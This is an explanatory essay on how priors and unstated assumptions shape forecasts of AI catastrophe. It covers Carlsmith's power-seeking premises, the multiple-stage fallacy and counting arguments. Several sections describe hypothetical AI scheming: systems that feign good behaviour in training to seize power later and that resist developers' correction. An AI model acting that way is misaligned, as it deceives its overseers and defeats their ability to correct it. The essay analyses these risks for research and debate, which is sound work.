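# Hidden assumptions and default priors in predictions about advanced AI

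## What hidden assumptions and default priors are, and why they matter so much here

Predictions about advanced AI, meaning systems well beyond those now in use, range from human extinction to a slow economic change like the one electricity brought. Informed people hold views at both ends, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they started from different assumptions before looking at any facts. A hidden assumption is a claim that a prediction depends on but that its author has not stated or defended. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before weighing the evidence at hand. A default prior is one adopted from habit, convention or a rule such as "treat all cases alike", without an argument for it.

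Hidden assumptions and default priors aren't mistakes in themselves, because nobody can argue for every premise and every forecast needs a starting point. But anyone deciding how far to trust a prediction needs to know how much of it comes from the evidence and how much from the starting point. In predictions about advanced AI, the starting point often influences the conclusion more than the evidence does.

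### How a prior and evidence combine

Bayes' rule, which determines how much evidence should change a belief, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, one part for and four against. The odds after seeing the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

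odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose Ruth and Omar read about the same laboratory result and agree that it is five times as likely if an AI catastrophe is coming than if none is. Ruth initially put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, so her odds become 5 to 999, about 0.5%. Omar started at 20%, or 1 to 4, so his odds become 5 to 4, about 56%. Neither has made an error, but Omar now thinks catastrophe is more likely than not while Ruth still thinks it very unlikely, because they started with different priors.

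Omar's odds were about 250 times Ruth's before they read the result, and they are still about 250 times hers. Evidence that both people read the same way multiplies both sets of odds equally, so it can never close that gap. With enough of it, though, both end up so near certainty that the gap stops mattering:

| Independent pieces of fivefold evidence | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% |
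| 1 | 0.5% | 56% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 86% |
| 3 | 11% | 97% |
| 4 | 38% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 76% | 99.9% |

The pieces of evidence have to be independent, which is a hard condition to meet (five essays repeating one argument count roughly as one piece). Where evidence is plentiful, people with very different priors reach similar conclusions. Nobody has yet observed the systems that predictions about advanced AI describe, so there is little agreed, independent evidence, and most arguments fall in the top rows of the table.

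Odds can also measure a disagreement. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Their odds differ by a factor of four or more, and if the true factor is close to four, one good piece of evidence could account for it. An unsigned essay, *But AI is Different*, describes a much wider split, with risk estimates of 0.01 and 0.5 from people who share the same facts. Those odds differ by a factor of 99, so one side would need nearly three pieces of evidence that the other lacks, each shifting the odds fivefold.

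Some writers reject such numbers altogether. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for frontier AI "even the relevant events cannot be fully enumerated", so probabilities lose much of their meaning. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who reports a 7% risk as if they had measured it, but a weaker reason to ignore the arithmetic. People who decline to name a number still decide whether a catastrophe is worth planning for, and that decision also depends on a starting assumption about how likely it is.

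Three kinds of assumption most affect people's starting probabilities and how they interpret evidence. The first is about where the starting probability comes from. Counting possible outcomes can give a very different answer from looking up how often similar things have happened. The second is about which explanations count as simple. Most people prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, but they may disagree about whether "the system wants power" is simpler than "the system repeats what its training rewarded". The third is about whether an AI system is more like a person with a single overriding aim, a loose collection of habits, or a tool inside an organisation.

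### Two opposed defaults

One view is that we should expect advanced AI to end badly unless someone shows why it will not. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the usual reasoning. People cannot specify exactly what they want a system to do, so its goal comes out wrong. Staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its goal unchanged would help the system achieve whatever goal it has, so a capable system will probably pursue those things too. A system that can improve itself may then become far more intelligent than people in a short time. When its makers notice the wrong goal and try to correct it, the system resists, and it succeeds because it can out-plan them.

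This assumes a system that has one final goal and keeps it, and whose abilities jump too quickly for anyone to correct it. Some people go further and start from the conclusion. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel points to a question that very worried people like to ask: "How would the world look different if AI wasn't going to kill everyone?" The question makes sense only if one starts with a high probability and needs evidence to lower it. One commenter on Garfinkel's post does argue for a high starting point, writing that if people build systems more powerful than themselves, a prior of 50% "might not be unreasonable".

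Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, defend the opposite default, that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, whose very large effects arrive slowly. They distinguish inventing methods from building products, and both from the long process of people and organisations changing how they work. Electric dynamos barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their plants around production lines.

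Their view depends on two large claims. One is that the main limits on AI lie outside the systems, in regulation, habit and the pace of real-world trials. The other is that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They give reasons for both, but they also say that the essay is "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". They describe what they take to be the median outcome and give no probabilities, so Omar could accept everything they write about the middle of the range and still keep his 20%. Reassuring arguments in general need to be read this way because, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, critics of the extinction scenario have mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces and seldom list their premises.

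The two defaults also affect how much an observation should change someone's mind. Suppose a system behaves well through years of low-stakes use. For Narayanan and Kapoor, this is strong evidence of safety, because organisations hand over consequential decisions only after a system has proved reliable on lesser ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone wanted them quickly would not stay in service. Other people expect scheming, in which a system behaves well in training in order to gain power later for goals its developers did not intend. They think a dangerous system would pass the same trials, so for them the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the good record changes almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, and that developers can catch it by looking inside a system and using other AI. The dispute is then about how well these methods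 detect deception, which researchers can study.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated the position twice. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls the thesis "almost tautological" to many readers and offers it as a "historically grounded default". They argue that because the thesis is about how AI spreads, not what it can do, neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change readers' minds about it. They play down recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, because better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system. They concede only in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. By July 2026 the exception was part of the main claim. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as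 one through recursive self-improvement. This version is better because it names something that would count against the default.

### Who has to prove what

Each side thinks the other bears the burden of proof, and each has a decent reason. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that anyone who wants to license AI models or limit who may have them must justify it. They add that such limits concentrate power and could leave society less resilient. The forum post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* starts from the size of the possible loss. It argues that if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade people will develop a technology humanity might not survive, that risk is credible and warrants research and precautions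 now.

Both are rules about action, and neither gives a probability. Ruth might support precautions at 1% while believing that things will very likely go well. Omar might oppose a licensing law at 56% because he thinks it illegitimate or useless. It is a mistake to go from "they have not proved it" to "so it is probably false", or from "we cannot rule it out" to "so we should expect it". Either inference treats a rule about who has the burden of proof as a prior, which nobody has defended.

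Evidence can also shift a default. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) writes that "AI cannot do X" was once a fair null hypothesis, the claim that stands until someone refutes it, but that the burden of proof now falls on whoever asserts such a limit. This is reasonable as a point about abilities, since each limit that AI passes makes the next claimed limit less believable. It is a weaker objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, who grant that abilities will keep growing and base their argument on what happens after that.

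### Can "AI is different" dissolve any precedent?

*But AI is Different* argues that the alarming case depends on a premise that no fact can count against. If someone points out that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, the reply is that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If they object that humans and chimpanzees do not strictly optimise for anything, the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system will find something to optimise. If they say that computing hardware limits self-improvement, the reply is that a smarter system will find a way round the limit. According to the essay, these replies treat superintelligence as unlike anything yet observed, assume that intelligence can overcome any bottleneck, and describe the system so vaguely that it can differ in whatever way the argument requires.

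If people do hold the premise that way, the charge is correct. A belief that fits every possible observation equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 for all of them, so no observation changes its probability from the prior.

Not everyone holds the premise that way. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the testable prediction that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce systems for which the supposed limits are irrelevant. theahura says the difference is generality, since earlier automation created new jobs for people, but a fully general AI could do the new jobs too. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* doesn't rely on the premise and argues for thirteen risks from superintelligence by historical analogy.

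A difference between AI and an earlier technology weakens the precedent only if it affects what caused the precedent. Electricity spread slowly because factories needed rebuilding, so AI's intelligence matters here only if it reduces the rebuilding needed to adopt it. AI Futures Project argues that it does, because people can fit a language model into their work much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, often without asking the institution. The two sides agree on little evidence even about present use. The AI Futures Project reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites a survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up one percentage point in a year.

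The charge also applies in the other direction. A commenter on *But AI is Different*, self-described as an autonomous AI agent, objects that grouping an unprecedented system with past technologies is as uncertain as exempting it from them. This objection applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. They hold that AI risk has no useful reference class, or set of comparable past cases, but their own default relies on past technologies. They can answer that they use history to judge how fast AI will be adopted, not how likely catastrophe is, but then history doesn't support low odds of catastrophe either. The meaning of "normal" can also be stretched. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* asks whether the word still fits a view that seems to allow for machines that can replace people in much of what they do. A default compatible even with such machines would be as hard to refute as the premise it opposes.

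### Why worry persists about risks that are hard to analyse

Garfinkel explains how a prior can last for years even when no one is being stubborn. On first hearing of a plausible threat to human survival, a person might reasonably put the chance that it is a major risk at about 10%. If the truth came out, there would then be a 90% chance of learning that it wasn't one. For some threats, people do learn much of the truth. Overpopulation alarmed serious people in the 1960s and 1970s but turned out not to be a major risk. Climate researchers can draw on tested models, past temperature changes and precise concepts such as sea level. For misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, Garfinkel finds mostly abstract arguments, rough analogies and observations of systems that may little resemble future ones. This evidence is too weak to move the initial 10% estimate, so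 people keep it.

He illustrates this with two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that pays. One has a model number, so a call to the manufacturer will probably reveal that it never pays, while the other has no markings. If the call does reveal that, the unmarked machine becomes the better bet, though nobody has learned anything good about it. Similarly, it can be rational to worry most about AI while expecting that better-informed people will one day find the worry excessive.

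Readers of the post objected to the 10%. One estimated that about 99 in 100 such first alarms would fall to a 1% risk on inspection. Even if the remaining one meant certain doom, the starting figure should then be at most 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or roughly 2%. Garfinkel replied that the number is somewhat arbitrary and meant only for the few most plausible threats. He would start honeybee collapse, for instance, below 1%. The exchange supports his point about priors, because when evidence is thin, the choice between 2% and 10% carries over almost unchanged into the conclusion. He suspects that some people start near 50%, while others, including him, start low and wait for arguments to raise their estimate.

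Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" in a narrower sense, for a risk that may in fact be zero and that further research could settle. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the question. They classify catastrophic misalignment the same way. But calling the asteroid risk speculative did not make it any smaller than 2% before those measurements came in, and astronomers already had telescopes that could settle the question, whereas for AI, people first have to work out what to measure.

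A reader can check a prediction by first writing it out as premises. The next step is to ask whether its probability comes from counting possibilities, whether it appeals to simplicity, and whether it assumes one agent with one goal. The reader can compare that assumption with how present systems behave, then examine the base rate or growth curve and the words and comparisons used. The last step is to find the assumption the two sides disagree about and test it.

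## Writing the prediction out as premises

A sentence such as "AI will probably end in catastrophe" is hard to check because it runs several claims together. To separate them, start from the conclusion and give it a date and a threshold, so that people could later tell whether it had come true. Then work backwards, asking at each point what would have to happen first. Put the answers in order and give each a probability on the assumption that everything before it has already happened. The probability of the whole chain is the product:

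P(all true) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

The word "given" is easy to neglect. Someone estimating the probability of the fourth claim has to imagine that the first three have come true and ask how likely the fourth would seem then, which may be very different from how likely it seems today.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known argument in this form is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Advanced systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Planning systems make and carry out plans using a model of the world. Systems are strategically aware if that model is fairly accurate about what they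 could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
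| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

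Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes of the same kind in which one of the premises is false, for instance if the incentives to build APS systems are weak but someone builds them out of scientific curiosity.

The thresholds are useful because a reader may well think that trillion-dollar AI accidents (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) are likely while human disempowerment is very unlikely. The table has a separate row for each, whereas a single overall number would hide the difference.

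Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on the figures. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to over 10%, a doubling that is small compared with the range from his low and high guesses. He didn't say in the report which premises' probabilities he had changed.

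Progress since 2021 has made the first premise much more likely. Setting its probability to 100% raises the product only to 7.9%, but an earlier arrival of advanced AI affects other premises too. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise partly reflects how much researchers might learn in 50 years, and they may now have far less time.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to review the draft and published twelve of the reviews. One of the most pessimistic came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of extinction from AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares put the product of the six premises' probabilities at about 69%. He got 77% from a shorter version with three premises, and thought even that was too low.

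The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

| Premise | Superforecasters (median) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 80% | 100% |
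| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 58% | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 6. An existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 0.2% | 5% | 69% |

The superforecasters' figures for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their overall estimate is still far below his because they give the last three premises together a chance of only 0.5%, against his 25% and Soares's 90%. They doubt that people would let the damage grow. They mostly agree that powerful AI is coming and that it will be hard to make safe, so trying to persuade them of either would be a waste of time.

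Their 40% for the last premise is a different sort of disagreement, because whether it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to take permanent control is, as Carlsmith remarks, largely a question of ethics, and a good forecasting record doesn't help much in answering it. He moved his own estimates only somewhat towards theirs, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

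### Finding the premises an author left out

A list of premises can look complete but be missing one. If every premise could be true and the conclusion still false, the argument needs another premise.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, applies this test to the usual argument for extinction. She sets out the argument in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed; their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe; and if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. She then lists the gaps she sees, adding that some can probably be filled, though she doesn't know how. For each gap, she describes what the world might look like if it matters, which is a good way to find out whether a premise could be false.

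People usually support the claim that the goals will be terrible by pointing out that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly human values. But human values differ from one person to the next, and most of us could live with a future shaped by somebody else's, so we could tolerate some distance from our own values. Let *d* be the distance between the values developers aim for and the values the system ends up with. For the claim to follow, *d* must be larger than the distance we could tolerate, but showing that training is imperfect shows only that *d* is above zero.

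Grace suspects that *d* might be small, since an AI that has learned from photographs what faces look like rarely leaves out the nose. She describes a world where superintelligent systems are everywhere and none has exactly the goals its makers intended. Even so, nobody told of a system's intentions could tell whether they were an AI's or a person's.

Grace acknowledges the main exception, which is that a scheming system would only pretend to have the intended values, and then *d* could be any size. The comparison with faces is also weaker than it looks, because an image generator mostly produces faces like those it learned from, while a very capable system would have to make choices unlike any in its training. Grace shows that the argument depends on two quantities nobody has measured, though she doesn't show that *d* is small. She treats the first step, that advanced AI will be goal-directed,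 in the same way, asking how strong the pressure towards goals is and how strong it would have to be to cause a disaster.

### Two procedures for listing and ranking assumptions

Intelligence agencies have the same problem, since an analyst who has followed a country for years may no longer notice what they take for granted. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a handbook for analysts, includes a procedure called the key assumptions check:

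1. Write down the current judgement where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that has to be true for the judgement to hold.
3. Challenge each one by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Keep only those the judgement cannot do without, and note what information would overturn them.

During the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, police spent weeks looking for a white van that witnesses had reported, while the two killers drove a blue car. Once "the sniper drives a white van" is on a list of premises, somebody has to say how good the evidence for it is, even though the claim is as plausible as before.

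The procedure works equally well on a reassuring prediction, such as "AI will spread slowly, so people will have time to correct its faults". This prediction needs at least three unstated premises: that slow adoption across the economy also means slow change inside AI companies, that faults will become apparent early, and that someone able to fix them will want to. All three can be challenged. AI companies could use their best systems in their own research long before hospitals or banks do. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system might behave well for years after deployment if seizing power was not yet worth the risk. He also notes that a careful company may fall behind a careless one if safety is expensive. These challenges don't refute the prediction, but anyone relying on it has to defend all three premises.

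James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes a method from the research organisation RAND that goes further by ranking the assumptions and then working out what to do about them. He wrote it for organisations with a plan to protect. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail. Here are his five steps, applied to a government that plans to deal with AI failures as they arise.

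| Step | Applied to the plan |
|---|---|
| 1. List the assumptions | People can contain a serious AI failure before the harm becomes permanent |
| 2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable | Without this one the plan collapses, and fast-improving or deceptive systems could break it |
| 3. Choose signposts, early signs that an assumption is weakening | Failures take longer to detect, or recur after developers have fixed them |
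| 4. Take shaping actions to keep the assumption true | Require monitoring, and prepare the power to recall systems |
| 5. Take hedging actions in case it fails anyway | Keep power grids and hospitals able to run without AI |

A premise is load-bearing if changing it would change the prediction. Every premise in a chain like Carlsmith's is load-bearing in the sense that setting it to zero makes the total zero. A more informative test is how far the total moves when one premise varies across the range that informed people defend. If Carlsmith's other five numbers stay fixed, the total is 0.6% with the superforecasters' 5% for the disempowerment of humanity and 12% with Soares's 95%, a factor of 19. Varying the premise about a trillion dollars of damage changes the total by a factor of about four, and varying any of the others changes it by less. Most of the effort spent examining Carlsmith's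 argument should therefore go to whether people could contain AI systems that had already done enormous damage.

### How the format lowers the answer

Multiplying six premises at 80% each gives 26%, and six at 90% each gives 53%. Someone might think every premise nearly certain, stop at 90% out of modesty, and end up at about 50% without ever having judged the conclusion to be that uncertain.

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at about 75%. Yudkowsky finds three errors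 in such reasoning. People fail to imagine how much seeing the earlier stages passed would change their minds about the later ones. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also favour middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, points out that the original 2% may have been reasonable, but that Silver was wrong to imply that Trump, having passed four stages, would still have only an even chance at each of the next two.

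The first error can matter a lot. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, people handle AI badly and each of six harmful steps has a 90% chance of happening. In the other, they handle it well and each step has a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in should give any single step a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those together gives 1.6%. But once the first step has happened, they are probably in the badly run world, so the second step has an 82% chance, the third 89%, and the rest about 90%. The correct product is 27%, 17 times as high.

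Soares thinks Carlsmith's estimate has a problem like this, and that one underlying cause probably drives several of the premises. Carlsmith accepts that such causes may exist and suggests very fast AI progress or general incompetence as possibilities. But he sees little reason for the technical difficulty of alignment to depend on when AI arrives or how well governments respond.

The multiplication itself is a rule of probability, so it can't be a fallacy. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had looked for alternative routes. He also wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a trap, which is fair, since Yudkowsky offers only two. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman adds that staged estimates make people think through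 the steps, which helps against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. Some predictions do require many things to happen. Carlsmith's example is that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery.

Soares suspects that the format produced Carlsmith's 5%. He observes that people who want to look reasonably uncertain drift towards 50% on each step, which gives 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and 5% falls between the two. But Carlsmith also tried three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%, so halving the number of steps hardly changed his answer. This is weak evidence that the format didn't matter because, as he admits, he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. A better test would be to ask people for an overall probability before they see any premises.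 The superforecasters' direct estimate of the whole chain was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Yudkowsky would predict a gap in that direction, but multiplying medians taken from different people can also create one.

A more recent dispute concerns a reassuring estimate. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on extinction from AI in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. The review gives five ways humanity might escape, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed:

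- people never build superintelligent agents (10%)
- ordinary training makes them safe (70%)
- better methods make them safe (70%)
- a near miss leads people to shut them down (60%)
- the systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%)

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, calls this a multiple-stage fallacy, although Bentham's Bulldog knew of that danger and says the figures are conditional. The two 70% figures are the most open to question. If ordinary training had failed, that would suggest the problem was harder than people had hoped, so better methods would probably fail more often too. If they failed 60% of the time instead of 30%, the total would double to 5.2%. The total also leaves out deliberate misuse of AI, to which Bentham's Bulldog separately gives 8%.

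Harms shows that the same habit can exaggerate a risk. Suppose someone splits the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Together, these modest-sounding estimates imply a 37% chance of surviving all hundred years and a 63% chance of extinction.

### Many routes to disaster

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that our survival requires many things to go right, so a single failure is enough for disaster. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. By his account, a leading organisation needs a workable way to use AI to prevent others from building a dangerous version, and enough time to make its own system safe. Researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, mostly without an advanced system to study. The organisation must also tell real solutions from fake ones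 under heavy pressure and avoid leaking the technology.

One commenter noticed that the list had no premise about whether a rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity, although the argument depends on this being close to certain. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is far from the limit, since AlphaGo Zero overtook 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of playing itself. He granted that this proves nothing about work in the physical world. Go also has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, which wars and economies lack. But the premise is now stated, with reasons that people can dispute.

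The format distorts this argument too. In his review of Carlsmith, Soares gives a made-up example in which survival requires 20 years of preparation (50%), an easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without meeting all three conditions. For instance, a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem. If humanity had even a one-in-three chance of surviving when any condition was unmet, the overall chance of survival would rise to 48%.

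The fictional dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* makes a similar objection. A pessimist argues that two dozen things will change once people can no longer correct an AI, and that some of the fixes for them are bound to fail. An optimist asks whether this is the same fallacy the pessimist has mocked elsewhere. If two dozen independent fixes each had a 90% chance of working, there would be only an 8% chance that all of them worked, but a team that gets the first twenty right will probably get the rest right too.

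A list of routes to disaster therefore needs probabilities as much as a list of steps does. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each route produces a large total when there are many routes. Ten mutually exclusive routes with a 2% chance each add up to 20%, but someone who guesses 5% for each gets 50%. People who make this kind of argument seldom write the numbers down, so the overestimate is hard to spot. They may just say the case for doom is disjunctive, meaning any one of several things would be enough to cause it.

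Soares gives no probabilities for the items on his list. He accepts that they are correlated, and that adding more of them can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. So his 90% depends much less on the length of the list than on his judgement that people will handle AI about as badly as he thinks the US government handled the start of the COVID pandemic.

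## Checking a probability that comes from counting possibilities

In arguments about advanced AI, the probability given to a premise often comes from counting possibilities. For example, someone might consider all the goals an AI system could have, notice that most of them would be bad for people, and conclude that the system will probably have a bad one. In a counting argument like this, an outcome is supposed to be likely because most of the possibilities in some space lead to it. The argument relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when we know of nothing that favours any of them.

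The principle works for a fair lottery because the organisers give every ticket the same chance. Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that dice are similar, because people make them so that each face comes up a sixth of the time. Someone who applied the principle to all the angles at which a die could come to rest would expect it to balance on an edge or a corner almost every time, and someone who applied it to just "a six" and "not a six" would expect a six on half of all throws.

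### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic example of this problem in 1889. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. Someone then draws a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Choose the chord's two ends at random, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its second end falls on the arc between the other two corners. The probability is 1/3.
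- Choose a radius at random and then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, and chords nearer the centre are longer, so the point has to fall on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. It has to fall within half a radius of the centre, and a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

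All three methods treat every case as equally likely, but they define the cases differently. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. Spinning a pointer twice to pick the ends gives a long chord a third of the time, while picking the midpoint with a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere in the circle gives one a quarter of the time.

Training determines which goals an AI system has, so a count of possible goals is informative only if training produces each goal with roughly the probability used in the count.

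### The counting argument for scheming

The most debated counting argument about AI concerns scheming. Carlsmith (2023) illustrates it in *Scheming AIs* with a system whose developers reward it for collecting gold coins during each training episode. To score well, a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as getting the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because it would collect coins now to gain power later. So if scheming is a good way to gain power, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that score well. Other things being equal, training should therefore produce a schemer.

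Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts it. It assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the high-scoring models. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner by counting restaurants. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he probably went to a Mexican restaurant. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes might do better spreading their probability over cuisines than over restaurants, although Carlsmith thinks the number of restaurants still matters a little.

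The strict argument also leaves out how strongly training selects among goals. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but factories still build cars. Suppose there were 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. Training adjusts a network in many small steps, and if each step could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to cancel those odds. As Carlsmith understands it, training a very large model may take more than a million steps. But the steps help only if they select against scheming, and a competent schemer also scores well. Carlsmith thinks they might select against it, because a schemer must spend effort on plotting that an honest system can spend on the task.

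Carlsmith does find a looser version persuasive, which he calls the hazy counting argument. The argument is that there seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up as a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think training would avoid them all, scheming deserves substantial weight. He wouldn't give similar weight to the idea that a system behaves well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that requires one peculiar goal. He admits that the argument is "unprincipled and informal".

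The hazy argument also doesn't lead to any particular number. Carlsmith's overall estimate is about 25%, for a system somewhat better than humans that pursues goals coherently and understands that it is in training. Someone else could accept every step of the argument and estimate 5%.

### The same reasoning predicts that networks can't learn

Belrose and Pope object that an argument of the same form leads to a false conclusion. A neural network overfits when it memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A network that has learned the real pattern must give specific answers to new questions, while one that overfits can answer them in any way. By this argument, there are "more" ways to overfit, so training should produce networks that overfit.

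One test case is a network learning to add two numbers of up to four digits each. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one answer to every pair, so there are about 10^430,100,828 possible functions. Training on 992 examples still leaves about 10^430,096,561 of them. The fraction of these that get even half of the new sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. Counting therefore implies that the network will almost certainly fail on new sums, but in experiments networks do learn to add. It also implies that larger networks will do worse, since they can represent more bad functions, but in practice wider networks usually do better.

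Networks can overfit. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some to fail on new data, and these scored almost perfectly on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Their internal settings were close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. Even so, ordinary training did not produce the bad networks, and it reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

This is a strong objection to the strict argument, because it shows that training isn't equally likely to produce every function that fits the data. But it doesn't support Belrose and Pope's further conclusion that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Someone who rejects a bad argument for a claim should return to the probability they would have given the claim without that argument, which need not be low. The 0.1% figure has to rest on the other reasons they briefly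 give for thinking that training works against schemers.

Critics say the hazy argument fails in the same way, since there are also many ways to overfit. Carlsmith replied that before anyone had seen the evidence, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability. He imagines that Bob's town has a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, along with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses. Learning that Bob went golfing last week tells us little about where he had dinner. To apply the lesson of overfitting to scheming, critics would have to name something that training favours and show that schemers lack it. Carlsmith points out that "behaving the same way on new data" doesn't meet this test, because a schemer pursues the same goal on old data and new.

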